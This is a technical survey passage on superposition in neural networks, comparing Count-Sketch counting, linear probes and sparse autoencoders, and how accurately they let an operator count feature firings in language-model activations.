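The toy model without a ReLU has the same form as a sketch, apart from its bias. Unlike a sketch, which keeps every feature, it drops features when it runs out of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain that storing extra features doesn't help a linear model, because the interference adds more squared error than storing them removes. Interference also adds error to a sketch's estimates, which is why setting small estimates to zero improved the average error in experiments by Aamand and colleagues.

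Fu and colleagues prove the theorem for a matrix of zeros and ones, not for a full Count-Sketch. It extends in the same way to random signs, which replace some of the ones with −1, but it does not cover taking the median of several rows, because a median is not linear. The matrix is also random rather than trained. Fu and colleagues note that principal component analysis, the standard way to find the best linear compression, would require keeping the whole stream and would produce a dense matrix.

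They therefore keep the random matrix for insertion and improve only the lookup. For a table without signs, the best linear decoder divides each bucket's total by the number of distinct items in it. If two items with counts of 1,000 and 50 share a bucket, the ordinary lookup returns 1,050 for both, and the improved lookup returns 525 for both. The total squared error falls by more than half, but the smaller item's estimate is still more than ten times its true count.

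Averaging works well only for items with similar counts, so Fu and colleagues sort network flows into groups by size and give each group its own buckets. In their simulations, this cut relative errors by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 compared with existing sketches. The method must also store each flow's group. For 2²⁰ dictionary features, storing the group in one byte per feature would take a megabyte, a quarter of the memory of an exact array with four-byte counters.

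### Representing a feature and reading it

The toy models show that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, but not how many dimensions it needs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that this number depends on how one decodes the features. They separate two claims that researchers often combine under the name "linear representation hypothesis".

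*Linear representation* means that **x** = *A***z** for every text, where each strength *z*ᵢ depends only on the text and not on the network. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature also has a probe, a vector **b**ᵢ whose inner product with **x** is within a tolerance ε of *z*ᵢ. The probe's output is

$$\langle \mathbf{b}_i,\mathbf{x}\rangle = z_i\,\langle \mathbf{b}_i,\mathbf{a}_i\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,\langle \mathbf{b}_i,\mathbf{a}_j\rangle$$

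and the sum on the right is the interference. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are enough if at most *k* features are active and their strengths lie between −1 and 1. The error must stay below ε for every feature and every such input. The last column of the table below is a calculation for 2²⁰ features with 50 active, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

| Decoder | Order of *d* | Example |
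|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | *k* log(*m*/*k*) | 500 |
| Linear probes, necessary | (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) | 6,400 |
| Linear probes, sufficient | *k*² log *m* | 35,000 |

The non-linear result comes from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its standard method, basis pursuit, picks the list **z** with the smallest sum of absolute strengths among all those that satisfy **x** = *A***z**. For a suitable *A*, which a random construction provides with high probability, this exactly recovers every list with at most *k* active features. Basis pursuit needs fewer dimensions because it estimates the strengths of all the features together. If two active features account for **x**, a third feature whose direction overlaps with theirs gets a strength of zero, whereas a linear probe for the third feature still responds to them.

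Count-Sketch's decoding is non-linear because it takes a median. The error bound by Charikar and colleagues excludes the *k* largest counts, so the error is zero if only *k* items have non-zero counts. A table with order *k* log *m* buckets in total then recovers every count exactly with high probability. This guarantee is weaker than the one for basis pursuit, which covers all sparse lists at once, because it applies to any one list chosen without knowledge of the hash functions.

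With linear probes, the number of features *m* can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions *d*, because the required *d* depends only logarithmically on *m*. Doubling *k*, the number of features active together, roughly quadruples the required width, whereas with basis pursuit the width only about doubles.

### Why linear probes need more dimensions

For the upper bound, Garg and colleagues set each entry of *A* to +1/√*d* or −1/√*d* at random, so each feature's direction has length 1, and use that direction as the feature's probe. If every pair of directions has an inner product smaller than ε/*k* in absolute value, the total interference from *k* active features is less than *k* × ε/*k* = ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given pair violates this limit falls exponentially with *d*(ε/*k*)². Summing this chance over all pairs shows that order (*k*/ε)² log *m*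 dimensions are enough.

Using the constants in this proof, a random matrix with about 650,000 dimensions meets the requirement with 99% probability for 2²⁰ features, 50 of them active, and ε = 0.5. That is about 0.6 dimensions per feature, which is hardly any compression. For a trillion features, however, the width rises only to about 1.2 million.

The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of directions and probes. Garg and colleagues show that overlapping directions need not cause interference, so it is not enough to prove that too many directions in a small space must overlap. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors **c**ᵢ, add a large multiple of one shared vector to every direction, and add the same multiple of a different, nearly orthogonal vector to every probe. All the directions then point almost the same way, as do all the probes, and each feature's direction is nearly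 at right angles to its own probe. The probes still work because the two shared vectors add almost nothing to the inner product of any direction with any probe. Such arrangements require long vectors, because if the lengths of directions and probes stay close to 1 and ε is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction.

Their proof therefore uses the table of responses, *B*ᵀ*A*, where the columns of *B* are the probes. Row *i* lists how strongly probe *i* responds to each feature.

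1. The responses on the diagonal must be close to 1, since each probe has to detect its own feature. The rank of the table, meaning its number of independent rows, is at most *d*.
2. A theorem by Alon from 2003 says that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If *d* is too small, any group of *m*/(4*k* + 1) features must therefore contain a pair with a response above ε/*k*.
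3. Draw a link between every such pair. No group of that size is free of links, so by Turán's theorem, a result about networks of links, there must be many of them. At least one probe then responds this strongly to 2*k* other features.
4. At least *k* of those 2*k* responses have the same sign. An input with exactly these *k* features active at full strength produces an interference above ε, which contradicts the assumption that the probe is accurate.

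The theorem requires ε to be greater than √5 *k*³ᐟ²/√*m*. In the example this limit is 0.77, so the theorem as stated does not apply to a tolerance of 0.5. Garg and colleagues consider the condition minor because they mainly have in mind values of *k* of order log *m*, which are smaller than 50 for a dictionary of this size.

### What a bias and an activation function add

After taking inner products, a real network layer usually adds a bias and applies a function such as a ReLU. Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to this case for features that are either 0 or 1. Even if the decoder only has to determine correctly whether each feature is present, the required width for *k* below √*m* is still of order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*).

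A bias shifts all of a probe's outputs equally, and an increasing activation function keeps them in the same order. If the final output separates texts with the feature from texts without it, some threshold on the plain inner product must separate them too. In the two-feature example, when at most one feature is active, a threshold of 0.5 on *x* correctly detects the first feature. The ReLU improves the estimate of that feature's strength by turning −1 into 0, but it doesn't improve detection.

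The lower bound concerns the worst combination of *k* features, so it doesn't contradict the results of Elhage and colleagues, who trained their models to reduce average squared error. A ReLU helps a great deal with average error because it removes small errors from the many absent features. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer decoder could gain.

### False firings on a typical token

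Most tokens are much easier to read than the worst case. The figures in this subsection are calculations under simple assumptions, not published measurements. Suppose the feature directions are random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, 50 features are active with strength 1, and a monitor records a firing whenever the inner product with a feature's direction exceeds 0.5. The interference on an inactive feature is a sum of 50 overlaps, each with a variance of 1/4,096. Its standard deviation is

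$$\sqrt{50/4{,}096} \approx 0.11$$

If the interference follows a Gaussian distribution, it exceeds 0.5, or about 4.5 standard deviations, roughly 3 times in a million. A dictionary of a million features then produces about 3 false firings per token, alongside 50 genuine ones.

These false firings are spread evenly over the dictionary, unlike genuine firings. Over 10⁸ tokens, each feature collects about 300 false firings. These barely change the count for a feature with 50,000 genuine firings. But a feature that genuinely fires once in a million tokens has only 100 genuine firings, so false ones outnumber them three to one. Even an exact counter would give a total of about 400 for the rare feature, and no sketch could correct the error, because the false firings are already in the stream.

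The result depends strongly on how many features are active, as the next table shows for a million features.

| Active features | Standard deviation | False firings per token |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.00008 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 |
| 300 | 0.27 | 32,000 |

The number of active features varies from token to token, so the tokens with the most active features would produce most of the false firings. At the running example's average of 7.2 active features, interference would almost never reach the threshold.

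With 50 active features, raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces false firings to about one in 35 tokens and misses only one genuine firing in about 7,000. It works this well only because every active feature has a strength of exactly 1. If strengths vary, a higher threshold also removes weak but genuine firings, and the measured firing rate of a feature that is usually weak could fall to almost zero.

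The assumption of random directions may matter even more. Suppose a rare feature has an overlap of 0.3 with a feature that fires on 1% of tokens. Whenever the common feature is active, the rare one's read-out starts at 0.3 and crosses 0.5 about 3% of the time. If the rare feature's true rate is one in a million, that gives around 340 false firings for every genuine one. Reading more text would not help, because the two features interfere in the same direction every time.

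The worst case is far outside the Gaussian range. Among a million random directions, the 50 that overlap most with a given probe would produce a read-out of about 3.3, more than six times the threshold, even though the probe's own feature is absent. To rule out every such combination, a random matrix needs the 650,000 dimensions calculated above. If the active features are a random selection, about 5,500 dimensions are enough to reduce false firings to fewer than one in ten tokens. In that case, the required width grows in proportion to *k* rather than *k*².

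The main uncertainty is therefore how closely the features in real text resemble a random selection. Related features tend to occur together, and if their directions also overlap, their contributions add up instead of cancelling.

In the same example, hashing the token's features into a single row of 4,096 buckets would make an inactive feature cross the threshold about 6,000 times in a million, because any collision with an active feature of the same sign is enough. That false-firing rate is 2,000 times as high as for dense directions, even though the variance is the same. Splitting nearly the same number of buckets into 21 rows of 195 and taking the median brings the rate back to about 3 in a million.

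### Computing with compressed features

Storing features takes fewer neurons than computing new ones from them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider networks whose inputs and outputs are compressed lists of features that are either on or off. Their tasks include computing many pairwise ANDs, each of which is on when two given input features are both on, and rearranging the features into a given order.

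A network built from square weight matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight provably needs at least order √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons to compute *m*′ output features. A layer of *n* neurons can therefore compute at most order *n*²/log *n* features. Merely representing *m*′ features can take as few as order log *m*′ neurons.

When errors are not allowed, the proof is a counting argument. A network that can perform any rearrangement of *m* features needs a different setting of its weights for each of the *m*! rearrangements. For 2²⁰ features, specifying one rearrangement takes about 19 million bits. At eight bits per weight, a network with a single square weight matrix needs at least 1,560 neurons to store them, whatever its activation function. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some errors.

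They also construct a network that computes the ANDs exactly with order √*m*′ log *m*′ neurons, close to the minimum. The construction assumes that only a small, fixed number of input features are active. For *v* active features, the required network size grows by a factor of order *v*2ᵛ log *m*, which makes the method unusable for *v* = 50. The lower bound applies to a design that can carry out every task in a family, so a network trained for one particular task might need fewer neurons if that task has a regular structure. The result suggests that a network can use far fewer features than the exponential number it can store, although *n*²/log *n* is not an estimate of the number of features in a real layer.

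### Measuring superposition by entropy

The actual number of features in a trained network is unknown, so researchers have to estimate how much it compresses them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do this with the output of a sparse autoencoder. They add up each latent's strength over many samples and divide by the total for all latents, which gives a share *p*ᵢ. The number of effective features is then

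$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where *H* is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Ten latents with equal shares count as ten effective features, while ten latents of which one has nearly the whole total count as little more than one. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means that the layer holds more effective features than neurons.

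A monitor that sums strengths already has the numbers this formula needs. In the running example, if every firing has equal strength, the formula gives about 11,000 effective features for a dictionary of more than a million. The measure therefore gives little information about rare features, because each has a tiny share.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure of effective features on 100 toy models, each with 20 features and five neurons, where they could examine the true directions. Values obtained through sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values computed directly from the models' weights. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, about 21,000 latents were active. For that layer, they report 5,600 effective features in one place and a peak of 10,000 in another.

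Bereska and colleagues interpret *F* as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, citing Shannon's theorem on lossless compression. That theorem concerns messages that name one item at a time, whereas a layer represents many active features at once, so the interpretation is less exact than the formula. *F* also depends on the autoencoder's settings. With a weak penalty on active latents, *F* kept rising as the researchers enlarged the dictionary, because the autoencoder split single features into several latents. With a stronger penalty it levelled off, and with a very strong one the latents stopped firing. The researchers therefore recommend comparing *F* only between networks analysed with identical settings, and not treating it as an absolute number of features.

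## Sparse autoencoders and the reliability of what they report, 2023–2026

In most monitors, a sparse autoencoder would produce the list of active features. It has to separate overlapping features with one matrix multiplication and a simple non-linear step, which causes some of its errors. Others come from its dictionary, whose entries may not match the features the operator wants to count.

### From activation vector to active latents

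An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector **x** into *m* strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of *W*enc is a linear probe for one latent, and each column of *W*dec is that latent's direction. The function σ sets most of the probes' outputs to zero. In the original design σ is a ReLU, and training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

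$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength and is weighted by λ. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so developers usually fix the directions at length 1.

The L1 penalty also makes strengths too small. If only one latent is active and its true strength is *a*, the loss for reporting a strength *f* is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 2.0 becomes 1.8, and any strength below 0.2 becomes zero. A monitor that sums strengths would get totals that are too low, and one that counts firings would miss the weakest ones.

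Two later designs replace the L1 penalty. TopK keeps the *k* largest outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes outputs above it through unchanged and sets the others to zero. Its training penalises the number of active latents instead of their strengths. The table shows four invented encoder outputs under each rule.

| Latent | Output before σ | ReLU | TopK with *k* = 2 | JumpReLU (threshold) |
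|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 (1.0) |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 (1.5) |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 (0.3) |
| D | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.3) |

Under TopK, a latent's count depends on the other latents. If a new kind of text activates enough other latents more strongly than a given latent, that latent stops firing even though its value before TopK hasn't changed. An operator comparing counts from two weeks could mistake this for a real fall in the feature. The personal-data detector that Goodfire built for Rakuten applies TopK to a whole sequence of tokens rather than to each token, so whether a latent fires on one word can depend on the rest of the passage.

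Dictionaries grew quickly at first. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues extracted more than 4,000 latents from a layer of 512 neurons. In 2024 OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had over 33 million. The later experiments described below use at most about a million latents per layer.

At these sizes the encoder uses far more memory than the counters. An encoder for 2²⁰ latents and 4,096 dimensions has about 4.3 billion weights, or 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, while an exact array of four-byte counters takes 4 megabytes. Replacing that array with a sketch would save less than a thousandth of the monitor's memory.

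### What a one-step encoder misses

Sparse coding, an older method, has no trained encoder. It keeps the dictionary fixed and, for each activation vector, searches in many small steps for the strengths that minimise the loss. An SAE encoder computes the strengths in a single pass. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's strengths and the best ones available. According to the 2026 paper *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find an optimal set of strengths for every activation vector.

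A small example shows why a standard encoder is not flexible enough. Suppose three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with the first pointing along the positive horizontal axis. If at most two features are active and strengths are never negative, every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one set of feature strengths. When feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 3, the activation is **x** = (−0.5, 2.6). An encoder that takes the dot product of **x** with each feature direction gets −0.5 for feature 1, 2.5 for feature 2 and −2 for feature 3. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the encoder detects feature 2 but misses feature 1.

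No other choice of probe solves the problem. When features 1 and 2 are active, the strength of feature 1 is *x*₁ + *x*₂/√3, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the coordinates of **x**. When features 1 and 3 are active, it is *x*₁ − *x*₂/√3. The correct formula depends on which other feature is active, but the encoder applies one fixed weighted sum for each latent. Sparse coding, like basis pursuit, can avoid this problem by estimating all the strengths together.

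O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder of this kind always has a gap when two or more features can be active and the layer has fewer dimensions than features. This holds even when the layer has enough dimensions for compressed sensing to recover the strengths. They argue that the encoder's outputs before σ span no more dimensions than the layer has, which is too few to produce the correct strengths for every sparse combination. The theorem concerns the full set of sparse inputs, so an encoder could still do well on combinations common in real text.

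To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per sample, and scored each method by the correlation between true and estimated strengths. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising the strengths separately for each sample scored highest. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others. The gap was larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

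They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on a layer of GPT-2 Small. To test how interpretable the latents were, they had one copy of GPT-4o describe each of 500 latents from the texts that activated it most strongly, and a second copy use that description to predict which other texts would activate the latent. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if the predictions include most of the right texts and few wrong ones. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and sparse coding.

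The poor result for sparse coding may reflect the implementation, which the researchers had not tuned for this scale. Sparse coding also set almost no strengths to exactly zero, so they ignored those below 0.00001. That left about 19 active latents per token, compared with 36 for the SAE. A monitor that used sparse coding would need its own threshold for counting a latent as active, and would have to run many optimisation steps on each token. An encoder with a hidden layer looks like the better compromise, since it still processes each token in one pass. O'Neill and colleagues did not measure the gap for TopK or JumpReLU.

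All three methods also failed to reconstruct roughly 6% of the activation signal (normalised squared error between 0.055 and 0.070). A feature that has no latent ends up in this remainder or distorts the strengths of other latents, and the count vector has no position for it. A monitor could store the average size of the remainder alongside the counts, so that the operator could treat a sudden increase as a warning that the dictionary no longer fits the traffic well.

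### When the data determine the dictionary

Better encoding is of limited use if two equally good dictionaries can describe the same activations with different features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions that rule this out. It assumes that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most *K* out of *M* true features, with non-negative strengths. The features' directions must be distinct enough that any two combinations of *K* features produce different vectors. For every set of *K* features, the strengths must also vary enough across inputs to fill all *K* dimensions.

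Under these conditions, any dictionary with the same *M* and *K* that describes every vector exactly is the true dictionary with its entries reordered. A smaller dictionary can also be exact, but only if some vectors need at least 2*K* active entries. The proof links each true direction to the entries that rebuild it in the alternative dictionary. If every vector uses fewer than 2*K* of those entries, any set of true directions is linked to at least as many entries. Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, then implies that each true direction can be paired with a different entry, so the alternative dictionary cannot be smaller.

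Real text can meet the last condition only approximately, because a dictionary of 2²⁰ features has about 10²³⁶ different sets of 50, and no corpus could contain them all.

In practice nobody knows *M*, and a trained dictionary probably has fewer entries than the network has features. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of *m* entries still recovers the most common features, provided that any two features sometimes appear apart and the training allows the right number of active entries. If *p*ᵢ is the firing rate of the feature of rank *i*, the theorem guarantees recovery when

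$$p_i \;\ge\; C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

for a constant *C*. The sum is the average number of active features per input that the dictionary has no room for.

This guarantee is very weak for firing rates like those in real dictionaries. For an exponent *z* above 1, it covers a number of features proportional to *m*¹⁻¹ᐟᶻ. At *z* = 1.2, the upper end of the range that *Progressive Coding* reports, this is about ten features for a dictionary of 2²⁰ entries, ignoring constants. At *z* = 1, it may cover almost nothing. Suppose firing rates follow the 0.5/*i* rule of the running example, but the network has twice as many features as the dictionary has entries. The firing rates of the features left out then add up to about 0.35 per token, more than the rate of any feature except the most common. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features, and they do not consider the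 bound tight.

They also tested the theory's predictions on two models that produce one vector for a whole text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

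These results support the idea that SAEs find something stable, but an operator can compare only some latents across dictionaries. A developer who replaces a 4,096-latent dictionary with a larger one could keep the history of about 70% of the latents and would have to start new counts for the rest. The share could differ for token-level activations inside a language model, which Peng and colleagues leave to future work.

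### Latents that miss their own cases

People usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If all of these mention watermelons, the latent looks like a watermelon feature. But the examples can't show how often a text mentions watermelons without activating it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated this in three steps:

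1. They collected 15 passages that activate a latent.
2. They gave the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new texts of the same kind.
3. They ran the new texts through the model and recorded the share that activated the latent, which they call its sensitivity.

They never used a written description of the latent, so a vague description could not lower the score. To check that the new texts were similar, human judges compared texts that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did. The judges found 79% of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of further genuine examples.

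The researchers measured SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on one layer of its open model Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those of about a million. Some latents did much worse, including ones that are easy to interpret. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth.

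A missed case reduces the count whatever data structure stores it. If a feature is present on *N* of *T* tokens, and the latent fires on a share *s* of those tokens and wrongly on a share *q* of the others, the expected count is

$$sN + q(T-N)$$

Suppose a topic occurs on 10,000 tokens, and its latent fires on only 60% of them and nowhere else. An exact counter then records 6,000 firings, 40% too few. A sketch with an error of 100 might return 5,900 or 6,100. Making the table ten times as large would bring the estimate closer to 6,000, but the count would still omit the 4,000 tokens the latent missed.

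Comparisons over time are less affected, as long as the sensitivity stays the same. If the topic doubles to 20,000 tokens, the count doubles to 12,000. But sensitivity can change with wording. If users start phrasing the topic in a way that the latent detects 80% of the time, the count rises from 6,000 to 8,000 even though the topic is no more common.

An operator could in principle correct the count by dividing it by the measured sensitivity. With only ten test texts, though, a measured sensitivity of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the corrected count could easily be anywhere from 8,000 to 13,500. A useful correction would need hundreds of test texts per latent that resemble the monitor's traffic.

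For common features, missed cases can cause more error than collisions. In the running example, a latent with a sensitivity of 0.86 that should fire 500,000 times misses 70,000 cases, about twice the 34,500 that collisions typically add or subtract in a row of 4,096 buckets. A latent with the same sensitivity that should fire 5,000 times misses 700 cases, far fewer than the typical collision error.

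The sensitivity of rare latents is largely unknown. Tian and colleagues included only latents that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, which would exclude about 94% of the dictionary in the running example. They also required latents to keep firing on shortened versions of the examples that activated them. Together, these filters removed 51% of latents in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 79% in dictionaries of a million, so the published averages describe the latents that were easiest to test.

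### Splitting and absorption

Some misses follow a pattern called absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on inputs that a more specific latent covers. If a dictionary has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra, the penalty on active latents is lower when the algebra latent alone represents an algebra text, so training leaves the mathematics latent inactive on algebra. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones, so no single latent covers the whole category.

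Peng and colleagues give a clear example using inputs that begin with the letter *a*. At each dictionary size, they picked the latent that best matched the letter, then measured the share of inputs it fired on for each of four two-letter beginnings.

| Dictionary size | *ah* | *ab* | *ap* | *as* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

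If a monitor received 1,000 inputs of each kind, the latent for *a* would fire about 3,800 times in the smallest dictionary, 2,000 times in the middle one and 3,900 times in the largest. In the middle dictionary, separate latents for *ab* and *ap* fired on 87% and 89% of their own inputs. An operator who knew which latents belonged together could count a token once if any of them fired, whereas adding the latents' counts would count some tokens twice.

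The general latent returns in the largest dictionary because that dictionary has room for both the letter and its combinations. Peng and colleagues found similar results for place names and species. In each of the three hierarchies, average recovery at every level was best with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. They therefore expect larger dictionaries to solve the problem, but Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow.

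Part of the disagreement probably comes from the number of active latents. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in their smallest dictionaries and 128 in their largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the dip for the letter *a* disappeared. Tian and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes at similar numbers of active latents. At a fixed size, they too found higher sensitivity when more latents were active. The groups also used different tests. Peng and colleagues checked whether any latent matches a known category, while Tian and colleagues checked whether each latent covers the kind of text in its own examples. A large dictionary can do well on the first test even if many of its other latents do badly on the second.

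For a monitor, both results favour allowing more active latents per token. This makes each count more complete but also increases the number of updates and, in a sketch, the noise from collisions.

### Latents from an untrained network

A latent can have high sensitivity and a clear description, yet not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models with random numbers as weights. As a control, they ran the trained models on random noise instead of the usual token vectors, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

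A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activate the latent. In many settings the scores for trained and random networks were similar, and for the largest model they overlapped across layers. The gap was wider for the smaller models. The control scored close to chance.

In the random networks, latents at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few, while in the trained networks, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A random network still gives each token a consistent activation, and an SAE can find that pattern even though the network has learned nothing.

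An accurate count of such a latent may still add little. If a latent fires only on the word "invoice", its count is the number of times that word appeared, which a program could get from the text without running the model. The operator can find these latents by recording how their firings are spread over different tokens, the measure Heap and colleagues used. Leaving them out would reserve the counters, and the shared buckets of a sketch, for latents that provide information a word count can't.

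### Probes for known targets

If the operator already knows what to look for, a trained probe is an alternative to a dictionary. In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two recognise user prompts with harmful intent. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

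A linear probe on the activation vector reached 0.999 on the new sources. The best single latent could not fit the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 latents fit them but did clearly worse than the probe on the new sources. Further SAE training on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to test whether the SAE had lost the relevant information. The AUROC was 0.002 lower on held-out prompts from the original sources and 0.048 lower on the new ones. Some of the information that distinguishes harmful prompts was therefore in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so no count of latents could include it.

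Goodfire reports the opposite ranking for personal data. The company trained detectors on artificial messages because it could not use real customers' details, and tested them on real traffic from Rakuten. Detectors that used an SAE's 32,768 latents kept their accuracy better on the real messages than those that used raw activations. They also had an F1 of 96%, against 51% for prompting the underlying model directly.

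This is a company's account of its own product, and it does not show that an SAE was necessary. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found as many exact matches as the SAE detector and more partial ones. On English text alone, the latents had no advantage over raw activations. Goodfire suggests that splitting was less of a problem in its small dictionary, and that the large difference between artificial and real messages may have favoured latents.

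Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, trained a monitor to detect topics instead of harms. As the model generates a response, the monitor labels each token with one of seven business topics. They trained it on 7,000 artificial conversations, using activations from the last ten layers of the open models Gemma 3 1B and 4B. The monitor also worked on text that the model generated itself, because the model computes a token's activations the same way whether it reads the token or generates it.

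The monitor used 1,500 of the 163,840 latents in the full dictionaries across the ten layers. On the larger model, monitors using latents that differed between topics were about as accurate as those using raw activations in two of three designs, and two points less accurate in the third. The SAE-based monitors had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those using raw activations.

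One of the selection rules kept the latents with the largest summed strengths, which are the ones a sketch would list as its top items. On the larger model, one monitor design scored 87.4% with these latents and 96.4% with latents chosen to distinguish topics. On text that the model wrote itself, 69% of tokens received a requested topic with the first set and 95% with the second. The most active latents can therefore be a poor guide to what a text is about.

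When the target is rare, a probe's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, just as false firings can for a rare feature. The operator can correct the total by measuring the rates of false alarms and missed cases on labelled examples. This is feasible for a few probes but not for a million latents.

### A few probes or a broad dictionary

When the operator can name the targets in advance, the evidence mostly favours probes. They take little compute to run and use the whole activation vector, and the operator can check each one against labelled examples. A monitor with 50 probes requires only 50 counters, so it does not need Count-Sketch.

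A dictionary is more useful than a fixed list of categories when nobody knows what will change. Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk into the responses, and because the topic monitor had no category for them, it labelled most of them as general news. In one configuration, the share of "general news" labels that were correct fell from 84% to 61%. An operator who looked only at the topic totals would have seen an apparent rise in news. A dictionary might have had latents for jokes, and their counts would have risen without anyone defining the category first.

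Smith and colleagues found a case like this in their own data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed this difference before making their comparison, so the linear probe outperformed the SAE on data that the SAE had helped to clean. They also note that another group found similar flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

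## How often dictionary features fire, and which assumptions that breaks, 2024–2026

A dictionary-based monitor has to track latents whose firing rates can differ by a factor of a million. How steeply the rates fall from common to rare latents determines how much noise the common ones add to the other counts and affects which features have a latent. Researchers have measured this decline for only a few dictionaries, usually while studying something else.

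### Firing rates in language models

The exponents between 1.00 and 1.20 that support the running example come from *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. The researchers trained three TopK dictionaries on activations from the second layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents and 64, 128 and 256 active per token, respectively. They ran each dictionary on 100,000 new tokens, sorted the latents by firing rate, and fitted a straight line to log rate against log rank. The line explained 87–89% of the variation. It matched the middle of the ranking, but the rates of the rarest latents fell more steeply.

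The power law must also break down for the most frequent latents. In all three dictionaries, the average latent fires on one token in 256. If the rates in the largest dictionary fell exactly as 1/*i*, the most frequent latent would have to fire 22 times per token, but a latent can fire at most once per token. If every rate is capped at 1, with the same exponent and the same average number of active latents per token, about 29 latents would fire on every token and about 290 on more than a tenth of tokens.

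If the power law held for every latent, even the rarest would fire roughly 20 to 45 times in a sample of 100,000 tokens, depending on the dictionary and the exponent. Much lower counts are therefore evidence that the bottom of the curve is too steep for a power law, though a sample of this size can't show how steep it is.

The sample also contained too few texts, only about 200 if each was a passage of 512 tokens, the length used in training. A latent for an unusual subject might fire 40 times in the one passage that mentions it and never in the others. If such a passage turns up once in 200 on average, the latent never fires in about 37% of samples, even though its expected count is 40. This effect could explain part of the steep tail. Drawing one token from each of 100,000 different texts would remove it.

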